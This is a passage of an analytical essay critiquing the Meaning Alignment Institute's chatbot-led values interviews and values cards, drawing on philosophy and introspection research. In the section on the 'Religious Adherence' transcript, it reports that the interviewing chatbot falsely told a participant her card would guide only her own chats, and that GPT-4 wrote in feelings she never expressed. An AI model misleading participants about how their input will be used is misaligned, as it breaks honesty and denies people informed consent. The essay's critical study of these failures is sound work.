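The restaurant example, however, fails Edelman's second test. If the two friends were sure to feel close wherever they ate, the person would stop looking for an intimate restaurant and might choose by price. The intimacy of the room is therefore a means to a close conversation. A defender can say that the person is attending to closeness, and looks for it in the room because that is where they have to choose. That is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on the wording, which a language model chooses in the institute's procedure. "A quiet corner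 table" is a means and "a place that allows intimacy" is a value, though both may lead to the same table.

Klingefjord and colleagues admit in a footnote that the distinction between a value and a means to an end is "a bit vague" and say that defending it is outside the scope of their paper. The distinction is at least as old as Plato, who has Socrates argue that people who condemn pleasure object only to its consequences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. An interviewer with fifteen minutes has to sort every line, including hard cases that philosophers can debate indefinitely.

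Some lines on published values cards seem to describe means rather than values. "Inspiring Discipline", a card from the case study, includes "STRATEGIES for instilling discipline", and a strategy is a means on any reading. "Honest Exchange", one of the paper's illustrations, includes precise phrasings "so we can engage with my actual intended meaning", which states their purpose. A person might also care about precise wording for its own sake, and the words "not merely" leave room for that. But a means is worth attending to only while it works. If the strategies stopped instilling discipline, nobody would want the chatbot to keep looking for them, yet the card includes no instruction to stop.

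### What Taylor, Bratman and Velleman contribute

The definition that Klingefjord and colleagues credit to Taylor is looser than Taylor's own idea. Taylor's 1977 essay *What is human agency?* starts from Harry Frankfurt's point that people have desires about their desires, and adds that people judge their desires in two ways. In weak evaluation, a person asks only which thing they want more, as when choosing between two pastries. In strong evaluation, they judge a desire as higher or lower, noble or base, courageous or cowardly. Meijer's *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (2018) traces strong evaluation back to Taylor's 1976 essay "Responsibility for Self".

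Taylor describes someone who struggles to resist rich desserts. He may think that cake is ruining his health and isn't worth it, or that being ruled by his appetite is beneath him. He eats less cake either way, but only the second thought is a strong evaluation. The example helps the institute's case, since a record of only what he ate would not show the difference.

But Taylor and the institute draw the line in different places. A person who chooses a pastry for its taste wants the taste for its own sake, so the criterion isn't merely instrumental, and nobody would ask a clone to eat the pastry for them. Taylor would still call this weak evaluation. The phrase "uphold, honor, or cherish" brings the 2024 definition closer to Taylor's view, as does the paper's account of a "meaningful choice", which borrows his contrast between noble and base. Definition 4.2 then loosens it again, because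 many people would say that good food is part of living well. The looser line may be better for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

Taylor also holds that nobody can do without strong evaluations. Owen Flanagan and Paul Johnston have offered counterexamples, and Laitinen defends Taylor against them in *Human agents as strong evaluators*. The institute depends on Taylor's claim more than it acknowledges. Klingefjord and colleagues instruct their interviewer to keep asking until it can confidently write a value in their format. If some people only weigh what they want on a given question, the interviewer will write them a card anyway.

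Michael Bratman, whom Edelman cites for the notion of a policy, argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people have little time to deliberate, so they make plans and stick to them unless something gives them reason to reconsider. A plan also rules out options, so someone who has decided to take the train stops looking at flights. This explains why habits of attention last, but not why some matter more than others, since flossing every night and being honest both count as policies.

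Edelman also draws on David Velleman's *Practical Reflection* (1989). Velleman argues that people want to understand what they are doing, and so tend to act in ways that make sense given how they see themselves. If he is right, a convincing new description of a person may change how that person acts. Taylor likewise thinks that putting what one cares about into words partly shapes it. A participant who reads on a card that she attends to "FEELINGS of loyalty" may come to care about loyalty more than she did before. This need not be a problem for the institute, which hopes the interview will help people see what is important to them. But it makes her agreement with the card weaker evidence that the card described her before the interview.

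### Ends outside the person

Edelman's tests are also biased, which does more damage than their vagueness. For example, a woman might give a tenth of her salary to whichever charity prevents the most deaths from malaria. Her only reason for comparing charities is that she doesn't want children to die. If a vaccine ended malaria, she would stop, and be delighted. She would gladly leave the comparison to a clone or a piece of software, and she checks the results constantly, so all four signs point to a means.

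Comparing charities is a means, but for her the children's survival is not a means to anything else. The tests show whether the attending matters for its own sake, and people often attend to something purely as a means because the end matters so much. The tests would give the same result for a parent watching a toddler beside a swimming pool, and for the mother in Edelman's draft who takes a miserable job to feed her children.

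The best reply is that the 2024 interviewer can go beyond the first policy and ask what good thing a rule is there to protect. The donor might answer that she looks for people whom everyone else overlooks. She might well refuse to hand that over to a clone, and a card about it would be true of her, but it would leave out her goal, that fewer children die. The 2021 draft defines such a goal as a state of the world that someone is working to achieve, and the 2024 paper says people often regard goals as strategies for pursuing some value. But the donor values attention to the overlooked as a means to her goal, because it saves them.

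Klingefjord and colleagues could treat the omission as a safety feature. They argue that a model guided by many values, each tied to its own context, is less likely to push a single goal too far, and a system told to minimise malaria deaths might indeed pursue that goal regardless of the harm it causes. The omission matters little for a chatbot that gives advice, but when a system helps a ministry divide up a health budget, the number of people who live or die is most of what citizens would want it to consider.

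### Convictions about other people

Edelman excludes one common meaning of "values", which he calls "social visions". These are ideas of what is right for everyone or for a group, such as how a father should behave. He also excludes political causes such as freedom, and standards that people push others to conform to. If someone attends to a thing only to spread such a vision or fit in with it, Edelman counts the attention policy as instrumental.

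The 2024 paper has a related category, ideological statements, which aim to justify one social order or political arrangement over another (Definition 4.4). By that definition, "slavery is wrong" is ideological. Edelman and colleagues complained in 2025 that rankings would show a society's rejection of slavery only as a change in tastes. The cards have a similar gap. An abolitionist's card could record that he looks for the dignity in each person he meets, but the interviewer would treat his claim that nobody may own another human being as a slogan to get past, because it justifies one social order over another.

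Klingefjord and colleagues give a transcript that shows how this happens. They had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was, partly by looking for strong judgements about other people's lives. Of the responses about the Christian girl, the one rated most ideological came from a participant who wrote that life is sacred to God, that the baby has a soul and feels pain, and that abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she recalled thinking she was pregnant in college, at a time when she would have had an abortion, and said she had since matured in her faith. The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", states that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs, and lists things such as feelings of loyalty and the consequences of not adhering.

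There is a good case that an interview like this can clarify a conviction. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that people take the same position for different reasons. One person opposes hierarchies because she wants to hear from those without power, another because he finds large hierarchies inefficient, and a third because his friends do. An interview can bring out these reasons in a way that a vote cannot. The participant with the card about religion did say that she turns to the Bible when she doesn't know what to do.

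But the participant's first message was about the child, while the card is about the user acting consistently with her own beliefs. If the girl belonged to a church that accepts abortion, a chatbot following the card would help her act on that church's teaching. The participant noticed a similar problem and accepted the card only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. She thought her belief was true and therefore binding on people who disagree, rather than a fact about herself that a chatbot should respect.

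Taylor's work only partly supports this approach. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), which the 2024 paper also cites, he treats respect for human life as one of the deepest and most widely shared moral intuitions. He separates people's sense of what they owe to others from their ideas of what makes a life full, but counts both as strong evaluation. A format that admits only what people consider part of living well fits their ideas of a full life much better than their sense of what they owe to others.

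The exclusion also affects the two sides unequally. In the paper's own comparison, the policies on the left are very nearly the pro-choice position applied to a conversation, while those on the right never mention the unborn child, so the interview leaves out the pro-life side's central conviction.

Definition 4.2 doesn't strictly require this, though. A card could include an attention policy such as "DANGERS to the life of the unborn child". This is a criterion for choosing, and the participant doesn't hold it merely as a means. She would say that heeding it is part of living well. It would fail Edelman's older tests for the same reason the malaria donor does, but the later definition allows it. The card could not, however, record her view that this consideration settles the matter. Bratman's point about plans suggests a remedy. If policies rule options out as well as bringing them to mind,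 a card could also list what its holder would refuse to consider.

A more practical defence is that the cards are meant to guide a chatbot that talks to people of every faith, and no chatbot can act both on the view that abortion is murder and on the view that it isn't. Citizens can take such convictions to elections and courts, and Klingefjord and colleagues describe their work as a complement to law. On this reading, the cards record the part of people's values that strangers can use together, which is defensible. But Klingefjord and colleagues also claim that value conflicts are "often illusory" because one of the values is really something else, such as a slogan. For a participant who believes that abortion kills a child, the conflict is real, and it goes away only because the definition of a value excludes her side.

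### Whether valuing is more than attending

The institute's theory gets some support from philosophers who study attention. In *The Ethics of Attention*, Watzl imagines knowing only the facts about a woman's attention: what she focuses on, what grabs her, what she never notices and how well she can control it. He argues that one could still draw an informative picture of her character, her values and what she cares about. A card contains far less. It has a few lines based on the person's own account and leaves out what she overlooks, which may be the most revealing part.

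Other philosophers think that attention is at most one part of valuing. In the essay "Valuing", Samuel Scheffler says that to value something is to believe that it is valuable, to be prone to certain emotions about it, to regard those emotions as merited, and to treat facts about it as reasons for action. A woman who values a friendship will feel hurt if her friend betrays her, think the hurt is justified, and cancel her plans when the friend is in trouble. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), likewise describes valuing as a set of attitudes that covers perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and conduct. She adds that different things call for different ways of valuing, so respect for a colleague is unlike love for a child.

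Someone can also attend to a thing without valuing it. Watzl repeats the philosopher Nicolas Bommarito's example of a teenager, influenced by Nietzsche, who pays close attention to his parents' support but takes it as proof of their weakness. A card that listed only "MOMENTS when my parents help me" would fit him as well as it would fit a grateful son. Definition 4.2 doesn't clearly exclude him, since he may think that spotting weakness is part of living well.

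The institute can answer that a card's wording conveys the attitude. A grateful son would attend to the generosity in his parents' help, while the boy would attend to the weakness in it. Many published lines use words of this kind, such as "HUMILITY" and "PURPOSE" on the "Epistemic Humility" card. This is a good answer, but it implies that a list of things to look for isn't enough by itself, and it relies heavily on the language model's choice of words.

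Modesty is harder to record on a values card. Watzl discusses the view that being modest means not finding your own merits especially noticeable. If that is right, modesty depends on what a person tends not to attend to. A card could list what she attends to instead, perhaps her colleagues' contributions, but a vain person can also be scrupulous about thanking colleagues.

The institute's best reply to Scheffler and Anderson is that a developer needs only part of what valuing involves. A chatbot has to notice openings for the girl to talk, but it doesn't have to feel hurt on her behalf. One of Watzl's examples supports this. Suppose an employer is prejudiced against some applicants and skims over the strengths on their CVs. She ought to give those strengths more attention, and it doesn't much matter whether she rereads the page or imagines the person at work.

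This reply deals with emotion better than with reasons. Two participants may both want the chatbot to look for an older relative the girl could talk to, one because an older person would help her think, and the other because an older person would probably talk her out of an abortion. Their cards could contain the same line, and the chatbot would serve both equally well until the girl mentioned that her grandmother once had an abortion and has never regretted it. Then only the first participant would still want the chatbot to suggest the grandmother.

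## Interviewing people about what they attend to

When Klingefjord and colleagues asked people about their values, most offered a goal, a norm, a rule or a slogan. The institute therefore built a chatbot to lead people from those answers to what they attend to.

### The questions

Each participant sees the message they picked, and the chatbot asks them to write what ChatGPT should consider when it responds. GPT-4 then makes up follow-up questions as the conversation goes along, drawing on four strategies in its instructions. Suppose a father picked the message about the boy who won't do his homework and writes "Kids need discipline."

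- The chatbot usually starts with similar choices. It asks the father what he pays attention to when he is deciding how to discipline a child.
- If he answers with a rule, such as "no screens before homework", the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule is there to protect. He might say that his daughter is proud of herself when she finishes something hard.
- If he can't answer, the chatbot can ask about his own history. It asks for a time when he lived by this value, or by a similar one, and what he paid attention to then.
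- If no story comes to mind, the chatbot can ask about someone he admires for living by the value, and what that person would pay attention to.

The last question departs from the definition of an attention policy, which is something a person looks for in their own choices. Klingefjord and colleagues think such values are hard to fake because people learn what to look for only by regularly living by them. A father who describes how his old football coach handled boys may never have handled a child that way himself. The institute could reply that admiration shows what someone would like to become, which is worth recording if the aim is to capture reflection. But the card would then describe an aspiration, and readers couldn't tell it from a card based on twenty years of practice.

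Once the chatbot has a set of attention policies, its instructions tell it to check that they are constitutive. Klingefjord and colleagues don't describe how it does this. In their published transcript, the chatbot asks none of Edelman's four questions, so GPT-4 may have made the judgement without consulting the participant. A second prompt then turns the policies into a card.

In the case study, 97% of participants reached a card, including some who began with a slogan like "Abortion is murder". This shows that ordinary people will finish the interview and that almost nobody gets stuck. It is much weaker evidence that the interviews worked, because a language model can write a card from nearly any conversation, including one in which the participant had nothing to report. A lower figure might have been more reassuring, since some people surely have no settled habit of attention about how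 to describe the weapons at the Capitol.

### Janet's job

In 2021 Edelman sketched a more demanding interview, using the example of Janet, the mother who takes a miserable job. She says that the job is the only way to feed her children, that she would feel crushing guilt and might lose custody if she turned it down, and that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. Data on choices would show only that she prefers this job to the alternatives. Edelman wants to find out which of these reasons guided her search.

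The interviewer first checks that taking responsibility is one of the interviewee's values by asking when it is important and how she decided that. If it is one of her values, she should know in detail when it matters. She might say it matters with her children and her elderly father but not with her brother, who has to sort out his own debts. She should also have come to it through a constitutive judgement, for instance by finding that her family became closer in ways she hadn't expected once she stopped leaving things to others.

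Even if she passes, responsibility may have had little to do with this particular choice. So the interviewer next asks which options she considered, and what led her to find and drop each one. Edelman expects a wide variety of options if she was looking for ways to take responsibility, and a narrower range if she was looking for any job that would feed the family. The invented answers below show the difference.

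| Question | If she was looking for ways to take responsibility | If she was looking for any wage |
|---|---|---|
| What else did you consider? | Moving in with her sister, asking the children's father for support, an evening course, a part-time job near the school | A warehouse, a call centre and a cleaning firm |
| What made you think of those? | She asked herself what her children would need from her over the next few years | She searched for whatever could start on Monday |
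| Why did you drop them? | The sister has no room, and the part-time job would have left her home in the afternoons but short of rent | They paid less or started later |

If Janet's answers are like those in the middle column, Edelman would treat the job as an expression of her values. If they are like those on the right, he would say that she is reacting to a tough situation and really prefers a better one in which she could choose by her values. He would not count that choice as evidence that the job benefits her, and he suggests asking whether she wishes her situation had been different.

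Asking Janet about her options is better than asking what she cares about, because she would have to invent a lot of detail to mislead the interviewer. But the variety of her options also depends on her circumstances. A mother with no relatives and rent due in three days will list few options however much responsibility means to her, while a woman with savings and a well-connected family can easily list many. Looking for a wage and looking for ways to take responsibility also overlap, since in Janet's position finding a wage is most of what taking responsibility involves.

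All four strategies in the 2024 interview involve asking what the participant paid attention to, not what their options were. Janet would therefore probably get a card about responsibility whichever search she had carried out. That may be acceptable if the aim is only to record her values, since she could hold the value without having acted on it this time. But it is a problem for the institute's claim that cards are grounded in people's history of choices, because nobody has checked that history.

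Edelman hoped in 2021 that researchers would learn how to automate such interviews from hundreds of conversations led by people. He wrote that he was not proposing the interviews as a way to collect data on a large scale. The institute automated them two years later, as one part of a procedure that typically took 15 minutes.

### Whose choices the interview is about

The opening question asks what ChatGPT should consider, not what the participant looks for, so it doesn't match the definition of a value. The follow-up questions are about the participant's own life, and the finished card is about ChatGPT again. Klingefjord and colleagues list this switch as a limitation because the best values for a human and for a model may differ.

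The first attention policy on the card "Igniting Curiosity", from the parenting message, is "MOMENTS when the user's eyes light up with interest." A parent or teacher can watch for this, but a chatbot that exchanges text with its user can't see their eyes. The model that wrote the card apparently turned something people do with children in person into an instruction for a machine.

Other slips would be harder to spot. A participant might pray with the girl who is considering an abortion if the girl were her friend, and still believe that a chatbot shouldn't pray with anyone. An interview that covers only her own choices would miss this belief. She also has no experience of a chatbot's position. Klingefjord and colleagues point out in a footnote that a conversational model may be talking with hundreds of millions of people, and that a human in that position would have some moral learning to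 do. A person who nudges a friend towards her own view does little harm, but a chatbot that did so in every conversation could change what a whole country thinks.

The institute has good reason to ask about people's own lives. Most people have decades of experience advising friends and almost none designing chatbots, so direct questions about chatbots tend to bring out general opinions. Anthropic's public consultation, for example, produced the statement "The AI should not give advice." The interview could keep the personal questions and end by asking whether the participant would want a chatbot to look for the same things and what it should leave to people.

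### Whether people know what guides their choices

Edelman admitted that a ranking has an advantage over an interview. People who are neither introspective nor eloquent can still express a preference, and their choices leave records such as purchases and votes. He wrote that information about constitutive attention policies takes more introspection and articulacy to provide and is "much harder to verify". He was not sure that anyone could overcome these difficulties.

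Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they choose as they do. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a supposed consumer survey which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

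In another study by Nisbett and Wilson, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of them chosen to prompt a particular answer later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were meant to think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, learning the pairs doubled the share of students giving the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said things like "My mother uses Tide."

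Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice rely on general ideas about what would plausibly cause it, rather than looking inward. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible. If participants answer the institute's chatbot this way, a card records what people in their culture believe a good adviser looks for. The cards would still be fluent and sensible, and would seem right to the people who approved them.

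Nisbett and Wilson said they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. They added that they had picked badly, because their own guesses about which influences would matter were no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking study have misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about. The study also leaves open the possibility that a shopper who said she was checking the weave may have been right that she checked it but wrong that it decided her choice. The institute needs her to be right about both, because it defines attention policies as criteria that people pay attention to in choosing.

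The case against introspection has weakened recently. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 Americans. In three of them, 723 people each made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, using a table that listed nine features of each option, such as a home's size and kitchen quality. They then rated how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers inferred from the choices how much weight each person had actually given each feature, and compared this with the person's ratings.

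People's ratings matched the weights in their choices well. The average correlation between the two was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's ratings rose and fell exactly with the weights, and 0 would mean no relation. When the researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, their predictions of the correlation averaged 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

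Many participants had an easy task, since about half of those choosing homes relied on a single feature and only had to name it. Without the people who relied on a single feature, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the features, for instance whether they had treated every feature they considered as equally important. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

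Morris and colleagues also tested whether people infer their reasons as an outside observer would, as Nisbett and Wilson's theory implies. They showed each of 421 new participants one earlier participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they stated that person's weights. These observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own choices that a motivated observer can't learn from seeing those choices. The researchers think this knowledge probably comes from introspection, though they don't claim to have proved it.

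This is encouraging for the institute, but its interviews are harder than these experiments. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of nine features to rate, while the institute's participants have to come up with the features themselves. Morris and colleagues also asked people to describe their choices in their own words, which is closer to a values interview, but did not analyse those answers in the article. Their participants were told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing and reported on their choices minutes later, whereas the institute's chatbot may ask about a conversation from ten years ago.

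Morris and colleagues themselves warn that people may be less aware of influences that nobody has laid out in a table, and that in social choices people may not want to know, or to reveal, what moved them. Advising a frightened girl is such a choice, since most people would like to think they had been kind. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, also hold that people cannot learn about much of their own mind through introspection, including some of the processes behind their attitudes.

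The accuracy of the reports also varied from person to person, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured, including how much insight people believed they had into themselves, predicted who would be accurate. So a participant's feeling that an interview captured what is important to them is a poor guide to whether it did. This matters because the case study relied heavily on asking participants how they felt about the result.

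The experiments measure how much weight people give something, which can differ from the attention that the cards record. Someone may check the price of every home without ever basing a decision on it. A closer test would track people's eyes as they chose and then ask them what they had looked at. That would be simple for homes in a table, but a person deciding what to tell a friend has nothing comparable to look at. Researchers could instead have people think aloud while they draft a reply to the girl, and compare what they mention with the card they approve a week later. Edelman also suggested asking a person's friends what they notice about the person, as when everyone admires a colleague's wit, and checking purchase records, which may show whether someone shops by price or by quality. The 2023 study used neither source.

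### A language model as the interviewer

A language model can help with Edelman's worry about articulacy. It can keep asking questions until a hesitant participant finds the right words, or it can supply the words. Supplying them helps the people who most need it, but the model is then most likely to replace the participant's meaning with its own.

Recent research suggests that language models can keep an interview going. Rogers and Carlsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to be interviewed by text, either by a trained non-expert or by a small AI model running on the researchers' own computers. Both kinds of interview took about the same time. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from students, though their answers to each question tended to be shorter. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. *AInterviewer*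 (2026), which appears to draw on the same experiment, reports that answers were equally relevant in both groups but slightly less specific with the AI, with an average specificity score of 3.5 against 3.8 for the human interviewers.

The gap in specificity was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 41 people could easily miss a modest difference, and a values card needs specific answers above all. The shorter answers may matter too, because an interviewer who asks twice as many questions in the same time is better suited to covering a list of topics than to hearing a whole story. The model was also tiny by 2026 standards, so a leading model might do better. Human experts might too, and *AInterviewer* does not claim that the software could replace them.

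Neither measure would detect a leading question. If the chatbot asks whether someone watches for signs that a friend feels judged, and the person agrees and elaborates, the answer will be relevant and specific. In the institute's published transcript, the chatbot asks whether consulting the Bible makes the participant more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agrees in nearly the same words. She may well have meant it, but the exchange would have gone the same way if she had only been polite.

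Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment that suggests how easily this can happen. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, though the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. When pressed, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. He had first shown some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part, so they seem to have found an explanation suggested by someone else more convincing than the true one.

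A chatbot that offers plausible reasons is in a similar position to Maier, except that it puts the reasons into words and asks the person to agree. The Meaning Alignment Institute recognised this danger, and says its chatbot checks twice that it isn't "incepting values" in participants and that a value does more than sound nice. The institute presents no evidence that the check works, and the same model that wrote the questions does the checking. Later models can probably follow an instruction to ask open questions more reliably than GPT-4 could. But they may also be better at guessing what a person is likely to care about, and a good guess is harder to resist than a bad one.

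The institute could measure the effect directly. It could give half of a new group of participants a chatbot that may only ask open questions, and the other half the original one. Readers who didn't know which chatbot a participant had used would then trace every line of each card to the participant or the chatbot. In a stricter test, the chatbot would suggest, halfway through, something that the participant had shown no sign of caring about. The proportion of cards that included it would indicate how much of an ordinary card might come from the chatbot.

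### Signs of a failed interview

Some failures are visible in the transcript. The clearest is when a card's important words appear first in the chatbot's messages and the participant does little except agree. Another is when a participant fails Edelman's first check because they can't recall a recent occasion, or can't name anything they considered and decided against. A participant saying that the policy "always" applies is also a reason to keep asking.

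A participant who keeps returning to the same claim while the chatbot moves on to feelings and personal growth probably thinks the chatbot has missed the point. The same is probably true of a participant who skips questions or whose answers shrink from paragraphs to single words. The chatbot may still produce a card, and the participant may accept it because the conversation has gone on long enough. A policy that a chatbot could not follow, such as watching for eyes that light up, suggests that nobody asked whether the participant wanted a machine to do what they do.

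Other failures show up only when someone compares interviews. If participants who began with opposite views and told very different stories end up with nearly identical cards, they may have found common ground, or the model may be writing the card it would write for anyone. Swapping the stories between transcripts and regenerating the cards would help distinguish these explanations, because cards that stayed the same could not have depended on the stories.

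The simplest comparison is to interview the same person again a month later with a chatbot that has no record of the first conversation. The two cards should direct a reader's attention to the same things, even if the wording differs. If they don't, the interviewer can ask what happened in between. Someone who has reflected on their values can usually name a cause, such as a talk with a sister or a mistake at work. If the person agrees with both cards and can't explain the difference, their values probably haven't changed, and at least one of the interviews failed.

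## Writing the card and checking that it says what the person means

A chat with the institute's interviewer can run to ten messages and cover several stories, while a values card usually has three or four lines. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 chose what to keep, and the participant then judged the resulting card.

### From chat to card

Once the second prompt has produced a card, the chatbot shows it to the participant and asks whether it reflects what they value and what they would like ChatGPT to pay attention to. It also asks what they would change, and Klingefjord and colleagues write that participants can keep editing until they are satisfied. Some participants saw a card first written for somebody else, because the software had classified it as expressing the same value as their own.

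GPT-4 has a lot of freedom in how it words a card. The father in the homework example said that his daughter is proud of herself when she finishes something hard. GPT-4 could turn this into "PRIDE a child feels after finishing something hard", or into "SENSE OF ACHIEVEMENT that comes from disciplined actions", a real line from the card "Inspiring Discipline". He would probably accept either, but the first directs a model to the child, while the second would suit an adult training for a marathon.

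The Meaning Alignment Institute had a reason to favour the broader kind of line. Its August 2023 post *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* explains that the language model writes the cards' wording, and that this makes it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same card. The narrowest wording that fits the participant would be the most accurate, but a card meant for many people to share has to leave out whatever would put the others off.

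In the post's extreme example, a participant states the value "white supremacy", and the interviewer looks for a motive that others can relate to, such as "protecting my community", until the participant agrees that the card has captured the underlying value. This is reasonable, since nobody should train a model on white supremacy and the new wording contains nothing racist. But the participant may agree only because, to him, "my community" means white people. Almost anyone could accept the same words and mean something else by them. A developer reading the card then couldn't tell that the people who endorsed it disagree.

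In a footnote to its October 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledges that a rule doesn't always have a value beneath it, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that really matters to the person. The resulting card may accurately describe the participant but not what they said.

### How "Do what Jesus would want" became "Religious Adherence"

The published transcript of the chatbot's conversation with the Christian woman who called abortion murder shows how a card is written. She began by telling the girl to do what Jesus would want. After her seventh message, the chatbot presented the card "Religious Adherence". The table matches each part of the card with the closest passage in the conversation.

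| On the card | In the conversation |
|---|---|
| Summary: ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs | She said that the Bible keeps her and other Christians on the right path |
| **SITUATIONS** where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions | The chatbot asked for a decision that her faith had guided, and she described one that it hadn't |
| **FEELINGS** of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles | Neither she nor the chatbot had mentioned loyalty or blessing; the feelings she named were fear and worry |
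| **ACTIONS** that align with the user's religious beliefs | The chatbot brought up aligning actions with religious teachings in its first reply |
| **CONSEQUENCES** of not adhering to religious beliefs | She regretted that she had not fully considered the outcome of her own actions |

The second line is odd because in her story about the pregnancy scare in college, her faith failed to guide her. The third line has no source in the chat. GPT-4 seems to have added a feeling that would be typical of a religious person.

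The conversation did contain material for a better card. When the chatbot asked what she attended to in looking back, she said that she now thinks of how others would feel and doesn't focus only on herself. She remembered how scared and worried she had been, and that she hadn't thought the decision through. The chatbot even listed these points in its next message as things she pays attention to. Then it asked about the Bible, and the card contains almost nothing else. An invented card that kept to what she said might include these lines:

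- **FEAR** that makes it hard to think about anyone but myself
- **PEOPLE** whose feelings my decision will affect
- **OUTCOMES** I haven't let myself consider
- **GUIDANCE** in the Bible when I don't know what to do

This card would still leave out the participant's conviction about abortion. But it would reflect her own experience, and a model that followed it would give a frightened girl more help.

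### Her objection

The participant responded to the card with "Yes exactly. As long as the person is a Christian." She didn't want it to encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist. She was clearly asking for a change, and the summary could easily have become "ChatGPT should help Christian users follow the Bible".

The chatbot instead told her that the card was specific to her and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". It added that ChatGPT would respect the beliefs of users with other religions, which was what she objected to. She said no, and repeated that she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false god. The chatbot then asked more narrowly whether the card reflected the values she would want ChatGPT to consider when talking to her. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her for submitting her value. The transcript ends there, with no amended card.

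The chatbot told her something false about the card. The institute was building one shared target, and its 2023 report describes the goal as a single model that would work for Republicans, Democrats and people across cultures. Klingefjord and colleagues report that her card entered the shared graph, in a branch about religion. She had said that only one faith leads to God, but the winning value in that branch, "Faith-anchored personal growth", would have ChatGPT consider each person's own relationship with their faith and their own conscience.

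So the card left out the condition she set and her reason for setting it, which was a belief about what is true. The phrase "the user's religious beliefs" covers Muslims and Buddhists as well as Christians. She also could not make an informed decision about her contribution, because a participant who believes that her card affects only her own chats has no reason to object to how it would affect other people's.

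The designers could say that the message came from a Christian girl, so her condition was met. The moral graph also ties values to contexts, and "when the user is a Christian" could have been one of them. That would have been a good solution, but the procedure had no way to turn an objection in the chat into a context. GPT-4 generated the contexts from the three messages, and participants saw them only later, when they compared values.

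They could also say that a chatbot for everybody can't favour one religion, whatever a participant wants. A developer can reasonably decide that, but then the interviewer should tell the participant that the shared model won't follow her condition, and the record should show that she disagreed. As it stands, a reader who sees only the card would think she supports religious pluralism.

Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success. They write that the process gathered her constitutive attention policies and that the card was "a substantial reduction in ideology". By that measure, dropping the condition was progress, because a card that applies to every religion is less partisan than one that favours Christians. But a card can become less ideological either because the participant moved past a slogan to a deeper value or because the writer removed one of the participant's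 convictions, and the measure can't distinguish the two.

One transcript can't show how often this happened, and participants whose first messages were less ideological probably had easier conversations. GPT-4 was also worse at following a long exchange than current models, which would be more likely to offer an amended card. But the false assurance about the study may have come from the model's instructions, in which case a better model would be just as likely to give it.

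### What the survey found

The main evidence that cards were accurate comes from a survey participants took at the end. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% felt well represented by the process. One question was "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 or 5 as agreement. The question covers both the participant's own card and the cards they voted for, so someone who disliked their own card but admired the others might still have answered 4. In the same survey, 89% thought their value's position in the final graph was fair, but that is a separate question from whether the card was accurate.

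The researchers also checked whether the process put off people with strong ideological views. They expected such participants might find it dishonest, as if the chatbot were trying to convert them. A language model rated how ideological participants' first messages were, and the researchers sorted participants into three groups by that rating. They found no correlation between the rating and the average answer to the survey question.

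This is reassuring if the danger is that religious or partisan participants feel insulted, but less reassuring about accuracy. Participants who began with a slogan usually ended with a card further from their first words than those who began with something like an attention policy did. If both groups were equally satisfied, the interview may have worked equally well for both, or the question may not have been sensitive to how far a card had moved, in which case it couldn't detect inaccurate cards either. The institute did report that approval varied by party, with Republicans endorsing the values even more strongly than Democrats.

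The researchers also surveyed the two Pol.is groups of 300 people. One group had repeated Anthropic's exercise, starting from 25 of the same statements. The other had discussed the abortion message, starting from the first 25 opening answers in the institute's own chats. The institute's participants gave higher scores than the Pol.is groups on every relevant question, including whether their contributions captured what they care about and whether they trusted the process.

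The consultation about abortion is a sensible comparison because it shows how people react to the same kind of raw opinion without an interview. But the two experiences differ in almost every way. The institute's participants had a personal conversation with a chatbot that thanked them, praised their thoughtfulness and wrote something about them. Many people would rate that above voting on strangers' comments, even if the card were wrong. The comparison has no group that was interviewed and then given a card based on someone else's interview.

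The institute warned in its 2023 report that participants had judged only the process, had never used a model trained on the result, and would probably be less satisfied once the graph had consequences they disliked. It also reported that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. That is good if the aim is reflection, but it makes accuracy harder to judge, because a card can match what someone thinks at the end of an interview without matching what they thought before it.

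### How much an approval is worth

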